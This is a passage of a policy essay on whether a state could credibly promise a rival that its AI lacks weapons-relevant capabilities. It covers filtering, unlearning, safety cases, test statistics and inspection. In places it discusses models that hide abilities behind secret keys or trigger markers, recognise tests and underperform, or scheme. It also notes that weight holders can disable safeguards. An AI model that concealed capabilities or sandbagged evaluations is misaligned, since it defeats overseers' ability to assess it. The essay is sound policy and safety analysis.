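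The modules helped most when half of the training data had no labels. In that case, the model with its modules off predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while a filtered model did as well as one 85% of the way through. The 60% figure overstates how much knowledge of those subjects remained, because much of predicting a virology paper is predicting English.

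To test whether the removal lasted, Roland and colleagues trained the models further on about half a million tokens from each removed subject. This mostly reversed unlearning by entropy maximisation, but the modular model resisted it about as well as a filtered model did. They say the test represents a limited adversary, and they expect that more data would partly restore the removed capabilities. O'Brien and colleagues had attacked their filtered models with about 600 times as much text. A rival could learn almost nothing from the smaller test about what a government could do.

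A more basic difficulty with hacking is that deleting the cybersecurity module may not remove the skill. The module learned from research papers, while ordinary program code went into the model's shared core. If hacking skill follows from programming skill, it will collect in the core and remain there after the module is deleted. Roland and colleagues concede that it may be impossible for any method to separate capabilities that overlap this much. They also don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product.

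Switching a module back on fully restores the model's knowledge of the subject, which is useful to a company that wants to give access only to trusted customers. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) describes a related scheme, in which one set of weights has both public capabilities and private ones that only the holder of a secret key can use. For either scheme to support a state's promise to a rival that its AI lacks a capability, the state would have to delete the module or never create the key.

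### What developers do in practice

In 2026, the leading developers mostly left dangerous capabilities in their models and restricted who could use those capabilities. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and OpenAI opens some of GPT-6 Astra's cyber functions to the public and restricts others.

Anthropic had taken a similar approach with Mythos Preview, which it withheld from the public over safety concerns, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). The company planned to test new safeguards on less capable models first, starting with request-blocking on Claude Opus 4.7. Security professionals who want to use Opus 4.7 for legitimate work, such as looking for flaws or testing a client's defences, can apply to a verification programme.

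Anthropic tried to reduce Opus 4.7's hacking skills during training, a rare public case of a leading developer trying to weaken a capability rather than only restrict its use. Anthropic did not report the size of the effect in its announcement, but much of the skill probably remained. Otherwise, the safeguards would have had little to block, and security professionals would have had little reason to apply for access.

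Casper and colleagues point out that anyone with a model's weights can trivially disable safeguards outside the model. They knew of only one open-weight model near the frontier, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had published tests of harmful retraining done before release. A state giving a guarantee would have or could get the weights, so it could switch the safeguards off or add its own defence ministry to the list of approved users. A rival would have to rely on that state's restraint, which a capability guarantee is meant to make unnecessary.

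Real removal would be better, but the owner could still keep a copy of what was removed. Unlearning, circuit breaking and distillation all start from a model that has the capability, and the owner can save that model. With confinement, the owner can save the module that holds the capability. A state that relied on any of these methods would have to destroy every earlier copy and convince its rival that none was left. Filtering the training data from the start would leave no complete model to save, although the state could still train one later.

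## Can an AI that does science be kept from contributing to weapons?

Suppose a state filters every document about weapons out of its training data and never trains a complete model. Its AI systems would still be good at science, since science is much of what the state wants them for. Critics of the guarantee can object that this leaves the danger in place for two reasons. A system might regain the missing knowledge by reading documents that its operator supplies, or by working it out. It might also produce ordinary research that people then turn into weapons without its help, which Patell and Guest call the problem of "dual-use AI inventions".

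### Reading what the filter removed

O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer questions about weapons-related biology once they had a summary of the relevant paper. A language model wrote the 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of published papers. It was told to write questions that experts could answer without the abstract, that other people would find hard, and that anyone with the abstract would find trivial.

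The test made recovery easy because each answer was in one short passage. Weapons research would require combining hundreds of papers, noticing where they disagree, and filling in what they leave out. A model that has never studied the field might do this badly.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the dangerous information, a person could use the tool without the model, so the model adds little. This is less reassuring about a defence ministry than about an amateur, because the ministry already has the documents, including secret ones that were never in the training data, and employs people who understand them. It is short of expert labour, which a model that reads thousands of reports a day could supply. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that a company could keep dual-use knowledge in a separate database and open it only to trusted users. A state could do the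 same for its own weapons laboratories, so its promise that its models lack this knowledge would give a rival very little assurance.

Kyle O'Brien, the study's first author, has since written that a robust solution must stop a model both from learning the dangerous knowledge and from reasoning about it in context. In the forum post *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien says this needs new science rather than more of the known techniques, and expects that aggressive filtering "may work for a time" but will fail as models improve. Even if someone found a solution, it could make the model a poor research assistant in neighbouring subjects, because research assistance consists mostly of reading papers and reasoning about them.

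### Working it out

Scientific results are more connected than historical dates, which nobody can deduce from one another. Many results follow from general laws and a few measurements, so deleting a result from an AI system achieves little if the laws and measurements remain.

*REDaCT* (2026) addresses this problem in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Its goals are to remove the influence of the forgotten data from both the reasoning and the answers, and to preserve performance on everything else. These goals conflict whenever the remaining material implies the forgotten fact, because a model that reasons well will work that fact out again. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) points out that tests can therefore mislead, since knowledge that seems to be gone when a tester asks one way may still be recoverable through related facts or several steps of inference.

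Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from harmless data that a filter has approved. Experiments so far suggest that models can reconstruct some of the knowledge that was filtered out, and that stronger models reconstruct more.

In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on facts about invented chatbots. The model could then infer which chatbot had produced particular examples of behaviour. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of this ability. The researchers consider such inferences far harder to monitor than reasoning in a prompt, because the model doesn't write them down.

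In a harder test, *Nothing from Something* (2026) trained small models, based on the 2019 design of GPT-2, on arithmetic that left out the number zero, then gave them problems that required it. The models struggled to come up with zero, but those that had first learned ordinary language did better.

When Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models without viral data, increasing model size produced only about a third of the usual improvement in predicting viral mutations, though the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 13% to 60%. Filtering also harmed predictions of how well a virus functions more than predictions of how stable its proteins are. A plausible reason is that stability depends on chemistry common to all proteins, while a virus's success depends on how that particular virus lives. If so, a model can reconstruct what follows from general principles but not the particulars left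 out of its training data. For example, it might work out the physics of a sonar system but not the sound of a rival's submarine.

These models were small or, in GPT-4o's case, more than two years old. A direct test would be to train a 2026 frontier model on data with a subject filtered out and see whether it could rediscover what was missing, but the training run would be very expensive.

Despite the finding that filtering has more effect on larger models, filtered models still improve with size. Judging by the figures that Maiwald and colleagues report, their largest filtered model predicted viral mutations somewhat better than their smallest unfiltered one. A rival cares about what the system can do, and a filtered American model in a few years' time might be able to do more than today's unfiltered models.

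Filtering training data is least effective against wonder weapons. A filter removes descriptions of weapons, but no wonder weapon exists, so nobody has described how to build one. Whether an AI system could design one depends on its ability to invent. People invented every existing weapon without first reading about it, and powerful AI is expected to outperform people, so it might be able to do the same.

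### Ordinary research that becomes a weapon

AI systems already design new experiments. Physics World reports that physicists trained a language model on examples pairing quantum states of light with blueprints for producing them. Given a desired state, the model writes a computer program describing how to build the experiment. The same research group showed in 2016 that automated searches could find unknown designs, and later tools revealed physical mechanisms that researchers had missed. This is basic research, but physicists study such states partly because they could make measurements more sensitive, and armed forces also want better sensors.

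A hypothetical case from materials science shows how hard it would be to intervene. Suppose a company that makes gas turbines for power stations asks an AI system for an alloy that stays strong at higher temperatures, since a hotter turbine gets more electricity from the same gas. The system reads published measurements, predicts which mixtures are promising, plans the tests and suggests a cheap way to manufacture the best one, all without anyone mentioning a weapon. Two years later, a defence contractor reads the patent and uses the alloy in a missile engine, which also has to withstand high temperatures. If the state wants thousands of interceptors, the cheap manufacturing method may be worth more to it than the alloy.

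| Where a guarantee could intervene | Effect on the missile | What civilians would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Filter out writing about missiles | Almost none, since the system didn't need it | Almost nothing |
| Stop the system from helping with alloys above a set temperature | The contractor must develop the alloy without AI | More efficient power stations and aircraft engines |
| Stop it from helping with manufacturing | The engine stays expensive | Cheaper parts across much of industry |
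| Remove materials science altogether | The system contributes no new material | Better batteries, solar cells and medical implants as well |

The temperature limit looks like the best compromise, but it is hard to see how a developer could build it into a model's knowledge. The chemistry is the same on both sides of the limit, so the model would have to know how to design the better alloy and refuse to do so. That would be a propensity guarantee, which someone with the weights could undo. A government could instead restrict who may buy the finished alloy, as governments already do with exports of sensitive materials, and leave the turbine company free to use it. But the state that made the promise would still have the alloy for its own missiles.

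The same difficulty arises in other fields. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* lists several pairs of uses with shared foundations. Modelling for vaccines and therapeutic antibodies overlaps with work on making viruses spread more easily. Improving an industrial chemical process resembles finding a way to make the ingredients of a chemical weapon. Designing reactors and producing medical isotopes use some of the same theory as nuclear weapons. In each case, a limit broad enough to cover the weapon would also cover research that hospitals or power companies want.

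*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) tries to preserve a model's scientific knowledge by leaving the hazardous knowledge in. During training, its method places a special marker before each hazardous sentence. Users' prompts don't contain the marker, so the model refuses hazardous requests by default. This may suit a company with that goal, but a government that knew the marker could presumably type it in to get the hazardous knowledge.

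Losing this research could also undermine the guarantee's purpose. Patell and Guest suggest that if the United States used powerful AI to help eradicate diseases, its adversaries would benefit too and might worry less about the technology. A guarantee that kept American AI out of biology would remove this source of reassurance.

### Can a useful system be safely weak?

A stronger version of the objection is that no list of limits could work, because any AI capable enough to be very useful is also capable enough to be dangerous. *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?* makes this argument on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

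The page's main example is an AI that only talks, but is persuasive enough that it could convince politicians everywhere to ban dangerous AI. It would have to predict how people might react to each thing it said, and find the few conversations that end in agreement. Machinery that can do this is general enough to use on other problems. In the page's analogy, an AI that has become very good at driving red cars will also be able to drive blue ones. Developers can't restrict the machinery to persuasion, because they train AI systems rather than designing them part by part.

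The page accepts that a system could be narrow enough to be safe, such as an AI that writes only mathematical proofs, which a trusted program could check. But according to the page, there is no known theorem whose proof would stop somebody else from building a dangerous AI. It accuses people who propose such systems of describing the AI as narrow when they discuss safety and as almost unlimited when they discuss benefits. It also notes that Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in the 1990s, did little for the economy, whereas ChatGPT made people expect a great deal from AI because it was general.

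Yudkowsky and Soares, who are worried about AI escaping human control, ask whether a safe system could prevent a catastrophe. For a guarantee between states, the system could do less, as long as it was useful enough for the state to accept its limits. Specialised protein models, for example, are narrow but very useful to biologists. The more a state wants its AI to do, the harder it is to keep that AI from contributing to weapons. If the United States wants AI that can replace its scientists in every field, that AI could also replace the scientists who work on weapons.

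The comparison with cars also assumes that the dangerous task requires nothing beyond what the harmless one does, just as a car's colour makes no difference to driving it. This is nearly true of hacking for a system that can program, if Anthropic is right about how Mythos Preview learned to hack, but the filtered models showed that it isn't true of work with viral proteins. The argument is therefore strongest for cyberattacks and for engineering in general, and weaker where the dangerous task depends on particular facts the system has never seen.

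### Cost, production and defence

Defenders of a guarantee can reply to the recovery objection that gaps in knowledge don't have to be permanent to be worthwhile. Rathi and Radford measured a 7,000-fold compute slowdown from filtering tokens and a 30-fold slowdown from filtering whole documents. If developers quadrupled their computing every year and these factors stayed the same, token filtering would put models about six years behind, and document filtering about two and a half. Six years is probably too high, because the measure favours Rathi and Radford's method. But Patell and Guest note that a rival may only need restraint to last until it catches up or finds some other advantage, so even a delay of two or three years could matter.

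Developers may also be able to make the knowledge harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated ordinary training on filtered text with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. To match an unfiltered model, their one-billion-weight model needed over 20 times as much further training on medical papers as a model with filtering alone. But Maiwald and colleagues estimated that reversing O'Brien's filter would cost at most $100, and twenty times that is still only $2,000. A government could also put the papers in the prompt and do no further training.

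Working out missing knowledge takes many steps, and mistakes accumulate. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, it will complete a chain of 20 steps about 36% of the time. At 99%, it will succeed 82% of the time. So a gap in a model's knowledge can be a serious obstacle for one generation of models and a minor one for the next. Gaps are most useful as a safeguard where checking a step means building something, and least useful where the model can check each step on a computer, as in software.

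None of this helps with inventions. The system that designed the turbine alloy had no gap to overcome. But a design isn't a weapon until somebody has tested it and produced it in quantity. Even with expert AI, a nuclear programme would still need enrichment plants, and putting a fleet of interceptors in orbit would take many launches that a rival could watch. The rival could therefore tolerate American AI that is excellent at metallurgy, as long as the rival could see what American factories were making and had time to respond.

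AI might shorten that time by speeding up design and production. The reply also fails for cyberattacks, which need no factories, and for the search for hidden nuclear forces, which a state could conduct with data it already has. A limit on the AI itself would be harder to replace for these two capabilities.

Another reply to the inventions objection is that AI may help defensive research more than offensive research. Most of the dual-use pairs have a protective side, such as vaccines and software security fixes. Whether this reassures a rival depends on who gets the protection. Other countries become safer if the United States shares these defenses, but if it keeps them to itself, it becomes less vulnerable while its rivals stay exposed.

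Even describing nuclear research as "defensive" can be misleading. Research into quieter submarines makes it harder for either side to disarm the other. Missile defence protects the country that has it but weakens its rival's ability to retaliate. China might therefore find an American breakthrough in missile defence more alarming than most new weapons.

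## How could a developer show that a capability is absent?

Showing that a model lacks a capability is harder than showing that it has one, which takes only a single successful demonstration. Suppose a company has filtered its training data, edited the finished model, and now believes that the model can't break into a military network. The company can show a sceptic only a list of tasks the model failed, so it also needs an argument that these failures are evidence of a missing capability.

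In nuclear power, aviation and several other industries, engineers write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) adapts the method to AI. It illustrates four kinds of argument with reasons why someone will not steal a diamond. The person may be an infant (inability), be in jail (control) or not be the sort of person who steals (trustworthiness), or the head of the security firm may have said that the diamond is safe (deference).

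Only an inability argument fits a capability guarantee. It claims that the system is too weak to cause the harm even if the developer published the weights and removed every restriction, which is much closer to what a rival state wants to know. A control argument depends on the developer's restrictions, and the rival fears the people who would impose them. A trustworthiness argument corresponds to a propensity guarantee.

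### From routes to harm to proxy tasks

The argument begins with a red team, testers who play the attacker and list ways someone could use the system to cause harm. Most of these would be dangerous to try, so the testers design safer proxy tasks, chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out the real plan. In one example from Clymer and colleagues, the plan is to break into an AI company's servers, and the proxy task is to spot weaknesses in a login system from a list of relevant information.

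The testers then try to draw out the model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation. They improve the prompts, add tools, and fine-tune the model on demonstrations of people doing the task. Clymer and colleagues call this kind of fine-tuning the gold standard, because failure after training on many worked examples is better evidence of inability than failure when first asked. The developer still has to argue that the fine-tuning would reveal the skill if it existed, that the model will stay incapable as people modify it, and that the red team is about as good at inventing plans as real attackers.

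*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to cyberattacks. It divides the danger into risk models, each with an attacker, a method of attack and a target. In its main example, a person with technical training but no security expertise uses the AI to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player proves success by retrieving a hidden string from a computer system. The testers measure how well people at different skill levels do without the AI. The claim holds even if the AI helps the non-expert somewhat, as long as it doesn't raise him to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice or above.

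Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test at least the easiest attacks, because a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones. That worked for weak models. By 2026, leading models were completing expert-level exercises in British government tests, so a developer could no longer point to failures on easy tasks. It would have to show that a model capable of difficult hacking fails at even harder hacking. A guarantee between states would also have to cover attacks by a government's own hackers, who are far above apprentice level. Testers would therefore need to measure what the model adds to the work of some of the best hackers in the world, few of whom are free to take part in an experiment.

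Clymer and colleagues think that inability arguments can be strong but will not last as AI improves. They expect that a system able to automate half of all cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, would have some of the dangerous capabilities they list. Powerful AI, as Patell and Guest define it, would be well past that point. Its developer would have to argue that a system excellent at almost everything cannot do a few particular things, and could not cite general weakness, which has been the best evidence for inability arguments so far.

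### What a run of failures proves

Suppose the testers run n independent trials and the model fails every time. If its true chance of success on each trial is p, the probability of seeing no success at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 failures in 300 trials, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%.

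At a 1% success rate, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 1,000 independent attempts will produce at least one success with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.996%. More generally, if testers see no successes in n attempts and the true success rate equals the resulting 95% upper confidence bound, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − 0.05^(N/n). So a state that makes only as many attempts as the testers did could have up to a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

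| Trials without a success | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Practically 100% |
| 300 | 1% | Over 99.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 58,000 | 0.005% | 5% |

To hold the state's chance of success to 5%, the testers need about 58 times as many clean trials as the state will make attempts. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that evaluating one model takes about 1,000 runs and at least a week or two of work. Testing a single capability to the level in the last row of the table would take 58 times as many runs and would cover only 1,000 attempts, while a state with large data centres could make a million.

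An ordinary safety test can be less strict than this, because a company that keeps its model's weights closed can limit how often a customer tries to elicit the capability and can cut off a suspicious account. Nobody can impose those restrictions on a government that holds the weights.

Repeated attempts help a state only if it can recognise a success and withstand the failures. Both conditions hold for someone developing an attack on common software, because they can test each version on a private copy. They often don't hold for a live attack on a nuclear command network, where the first mistake may alert the defenders, or for a new weapon, where each failure may destroy a prototype.

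The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, and real ones often aren't. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An average success rate of 1% against computer networks could therefore mean that every attempt has a 1% chance of success, whatever the network, in which case a persistent state would eventually get into all of them. It could also mean that attacks always succeed on one network in a hundred and never on the rest. Repeated attempts would then gain nothing, but a rival state would still want to know whether the vulnerable network was one of its own.

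Repeating a test on the same few tasks adds less evidence than testing on new ones. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, 31 of which take a human eight hours or longer. It runs each task six times. A model that failed every run of the 31 long tasks would have 186 failures, which would put the 95% upper bound on its success rate at 1.6%. But if each task is either within the model's ability or beyond it, six runs of a task provide no more evidence than one, and the bound rises to about 9%.

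A developer can get much stronger evidence by testing the parts of a task. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, as one of the British government's simulated attacks does, and the model gets each step right half the time and can't retry. Its chance of finishing is about one in four billion, which is too low to measure by running whole attacks. Clymer and colleagues recommend this kind of evidence, along with tests on easier versions of the task, because it shows how far a model is from the dangerous capability, a distance they call a margin of safety. But the margin can disappear quickly. If the next model gets each step right 90% of the time, its chance of finishing rises to about 3%, and retries would raise it further.

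### Gaps that more trials would not close

All these calculations depend on the testers having chosen the right task. Goemans and colleagues distinguish conventional cyberattacks, which experts can list from experience, from novel ones, which they can't. They propose that the developer watch for novel attacks after release, revise the safety case, and take the model offline in an emergency. This gives a rival state little assurance, because it would discover a novel attack by suffering it, and the government behind the attack would not switch off its own model. The problem is worse for wonder weapons, since every route to one is novel. Goemans and colleagues say that not knowing whether an analysis is complete may be the core challenge for AI safety cases.

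Elicitation can also fall short. Clymer and colleagues write that fine-tuning could miss a skill the model has if the demonstrations are too few or too similar, if the training goes wrong, or if the model can do the task by a method the demonstrators didn't use. Goemans and colleagues would have testers keep improving prompts, tools and training until further effort brings little gain. They concede that a state may have better training material, such as a secret collection of software flaws, than any evaluator, and suggest setting the threshold low enough to allow for this.

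There is no sharp line between drawing out a skill and teaching it. In an inability argument, the developer assumes that an attacker can retrain the model. By that standard, Maiwald and colleagues' filtered protein models did not lack the ability to work with viruses, because retraining them cost less than $80. For a guarantee, the two states would have to agree on how much retraining counts, and the developer would have to show that nobody can give the model the capability for less than a stated cost, rather than that the model lacks it outright.

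Tools also improve after testing ends. Clymer and colleagues point to scaffolding, the software and prompting methods built around a model, such as the prompts that first got models to reason step by step. They doubt that a red team will find the best scaffolding for any given task. A company can monitor for new methods and withdraw a model that becomes dangerous, provided nobody has stolen the weights, but a state that gains a useful weapon this way has no reason to withdraw it.

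Some tests are also now too easy to measure the limits of what models can do. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes half the time. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When a model succeeds at nearly every task in a test, the result gives only a lower bound on its ability. To show that a model lacks a capability, a developer needs tasks that the model fails and that are realistic enough for the failure to be evidence of inability outside the test. Such tasks are expensive to make, because METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks to learn how long they take. A test that resembled a months-long intrusion would need months of expert time for each human attempt.

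METR's tasks are also cleaner than real work, and METR has found that AI systems do worse on messier tasks. A developer could fairly argue that a high score overstates what its model would achieve against a real opponent. But to rely on this argument in a guarantee, the developer would need to measure how much messiness reduces performance, which would again require realistic tests.

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) notes that realistic tests of manipulation, unlike many other tests of dangerous capabilities, need human participants. A developer can run a hacking exercise thousands of times overnight, but to test persuasion it has to recruit people for each conversation, and it can't ethically try to manipulate them into serious harm.

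Finally, models may recognise tests or underperform on them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes among the limits of its own assessment the possibility that models' awareness of tests is more widespread than the company believes.

### One published argument and its reviewers

In 2025 Google DeepMind published an inability argument, which held that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims of its own. That is a different risk from one state gaining a decisive advantage, but an argument for a guarantee would have the same form. DeepMind claimed that to cause such harm, a model would need both to hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans could and to understand its own situation. It then used proxy tasks to argue that Gemini fell short. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* calls this kind of argument indirect, because it rests on the model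 lacking a skill that the harm supposedly requires. If the harm doesn't require that skill, the argument fails even if the tests are good.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) disputes the premise that an AI would need exceptional stealth to cause serious harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Nobody had hidden anything; the update did its damage because it had privileged access and the ordinary checks failed. An AI with similar access might also cause harm without exceptional stealth.

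The six reviewers also found that the test results moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked great stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. They concluded that tests of behaviour can't, by themselves, give the assurance that a high-stakes decision needs. Barrett and colleagues were deliberately trying to show that the system was unsafe, and they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the argument to make a decision or had published it only as research. They also praised DeepMind's openness and said that the gaps reflect the state of the whole field.

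They also raised the concern that a model is more useful when it understands its situation, so the developer is working to increase an ability that the safety case requires the model to lack. A company that promises its programming assistant can't hack would have the same problem.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) rebuilds DeepMind's case with more weight on monitoring and other controls. It says that many of the objections "would be fatal for an inability argument alone", and sees strong reasons to drop the inability part altogether. This change makes sense for a company worried about a disobedient model or a malicious customer, but it leaves a capability guarantee without support, because the state giving the guarantee would run the controls.

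### What developers claim now

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model with CB-2 capabilities could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, judges "with some uncertainty" that the model has crossed CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic had reached the same finding for Claude Opus 5 in July.

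The automated tests relevant to CB-2 include designing RNA sequences and predicting how well engineered virus shells package their contents. These tasks are proxies for inventing a weapon, and a developer needs a good deal of argument to connect the two.

Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards could carry out influence operations. The model scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic calls the result inconclusive because the test is apparently now too easy for the model and the targets were simulated people.

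OpenAI's findings on hacking changed within a month. In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from a general instruction. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of tests on an existing model.

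On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated the Astra model Critical. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke through the defences of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system. OpenAI released the model on 3 September with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

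A few successes were enough to show that Astra had a capability, but nothing in these documents shows as conclusively that a model lacks one. Anthropic's finding on CB-2 means that its evaluators have not seen enough to conclude that the model has the capability. A company may reasonably act on that, since it has other safeguards and can add more if it turns out to be wrong. A rival state has neither advantage, and would want the capability treated as present until someone shows otherwise, with "cannot rule out" and "inconclusive" both counted as failed tests.

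Companies sometimes reverse the burden of proof for their own purposes, taking precautions when they cannot show that a capability is absent. OpenAI tightened security around Astra before it was sure of Astra's capabilities. According to the *System card* for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic released the model in 2025 with stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model gave a level of help with biological weapons that required them.

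The closest thing to a claim that a capability is absent concerns older models. In a September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could not meaningfully help a skilled person with dangerous biological research, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*. myportal.gr's *Η Anthropic απέτρεψε απόπειρα χρήσης της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* reported that the company said the evidence for its current models is no longer certain and that it can't give the same assurance. The older models' comfortable margin of safety disappeared within about a year.

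*Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's tests on Mythos Preview, reports that since February 2026 the company's policy has put less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on assessing overall risk. Overall risk can be low because safeguards are good, so a rival would learn little from a low-risk assessment about what the model can do without them.

### Looking inside the model

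Barrett and colleagues observe that testers see only what a model does on particular tasks, while a claim that it lacks a capability is about what is inside it. Interpretability researchers try to examine the inside directly, for example with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect a particular piece of information. If a probe detects a software flaw before the model has mentioned it, the model has probably noticed the flaw. If the probe finds nothing, the model may lack the information or may store it in a form the probe can't read. Like testing, inspection can therefore miss a capability that is present, unless researchers can account for everything in the weights, which nobody has done for a large model.

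Inspecting a model's weights would be most useful against capabilities that someone has hidden. Researchers have described models that show some of their abilities only to a user with a secret key. A tester without the key could run a million trials and see no sign of such an ability. This wouldn't show that the ability is absent, because the 3/n rule applies only to the kinds of prompt that the tester tried. Finding the ability in the weights might be the only way for such a tester to detect it.

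Absence is easier to show for an isolated fact than for a skill such as hacking. Deeb and Roger define complete removal of a fact to mean that the weights carry no information about the answer, so a researcher would at least know what to prove. A skill has no single answer to look for. Even a complete map of the model might not show whether it can hack, because much of what it showed would be knowledge that any good programmer needs.

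Records of how the developer made the model could supply some of the missing evidence. Barrett and colleagues point out that aviation, nuclear power and medicine require evidence about how the maker designed and built a product, as well as tests of the finished product. If a developer could document everything a model had trained on, and the list contained no submarine recordings, that would be better evidence that the model couldn't find submarines than any number of tests in which it failed to find them. The same records would be much less useful for ruling out hacking ability, since they would show a lot of ordinary computer code and nothing suspicious.

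A formal proof would be stronger than tests or records because it covers every possible input, but it requires an exact statement to prove. "The model never produces a program that escapes from this particular sandbox" is exact but covers only one target, while "the model cannot design a weapon that upsets the nuclear balance" has no mathematical definition. Proofs are easier for narrow systems, such as a protein model that can output only the letters for amino acids.

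A proof about one set of weights would also no longer apply after retraining. To cover a state that can retrain its model, the proof would have to show that no training run below a certain cost, on any data, would produce the capability. Computer scientists find it extremely hard to prove that every possible method of solving a problem requires a lot of computation, even for much simpler problems. Clymer and colleagues list interpretability and formal certification under control and trustworthiness, not inability. Proving that a model will always refuse to build weapons may be easier than proving that it can't build them, but would support only a propensity guarantee.

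## How could a rival state check the guarantee?

Even if American scientists were satisfied that none of their country's AI systems could break into a nuclear command network, China would still have to decide whether to believe them. According to Patell and Guest, a rival would have to accept that the highly capable US systems it knows about lack the dangerous capabilities, and that the United States has no other highly capable systems.

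Both are negative claims, so no single observation can prove them. Chinese inspectors could disprove the first by finding a model that could do the forbidden thing, or the second by finding a secret data centre. If they found nothing, the strength of that evidence would depend on how thoroughly they had searched. For the first claim, they would at least have a specific file of weights to examine, while the second covers every building in the United States and any computers the country could use abroad.

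*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, divides the problem into four tasks. Inspectors have to check that the declared models were trained as the state described, that these models have the promised properties, that known data centres have no unexplained computing time, and that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. The tasks depend on one another because a state could submit a harmless model for testing and run a different one elsewhere.

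### Inspecting a known system

If the United States offers one of its models to China for inspection, the developer first has to commit to a fixed set of weights. It can do this by running the weights through a hash function, a standard cryptographic tool that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and giving China the string. Changing a single weight produces a different string, so the developer is tied to one version of the model. Nobody can work backwards from the string to the weights.

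The two sides then need a computer that both trust. The Americans could fake the result if the test ran on their machine, and the Chinese could copy the weights if it ran on theirs. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that run only code both parties have approved and hide the data from each of them. Nvidia's chips already offer a version of this. The machine would check that the weights match the string, run the agreed tests, and release only a signed statement of whether the model passed.

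Finally, the United States has to show that the model it uses is the one that passed. Each chip in its data centres could report the string for the weights it has loaded, if all the chips were secure enough for China to believe the reports. Another method is recomputation, in which inspectors record a random sample of the requests that a data centre handled, run them again on a trusted machine with the committed weights, and compare the outputs. AI chips don't always give exactly the same output for the same request, so the inspectors also have to tell ordinary variation from cheating. Baker and colleagues outline solutions to this and other problems.

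Recomputation is good at catching large-scale cheating. If the data centre used a forbidden model for 1% of its requests, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But a thousand requests might be enough to plan an attack, and if the data centre used the forbidden model for 1,000 requests out of a billion, the same sample would have only about a 0.03% chance of catching one.

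The trusted machine is also a weak point. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure against a well-resourced state, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) reports that current trusted execution environments were not built to withstand sustained attack by highly capable adversaries. Here the adversary would be the American government, and the chips would be in its own country. The inspection would also need a lot of computing, because the trusted machine has to train the model as well as test it. A model that fails a capability test might pass after fine-tuning.

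### What a test gives away

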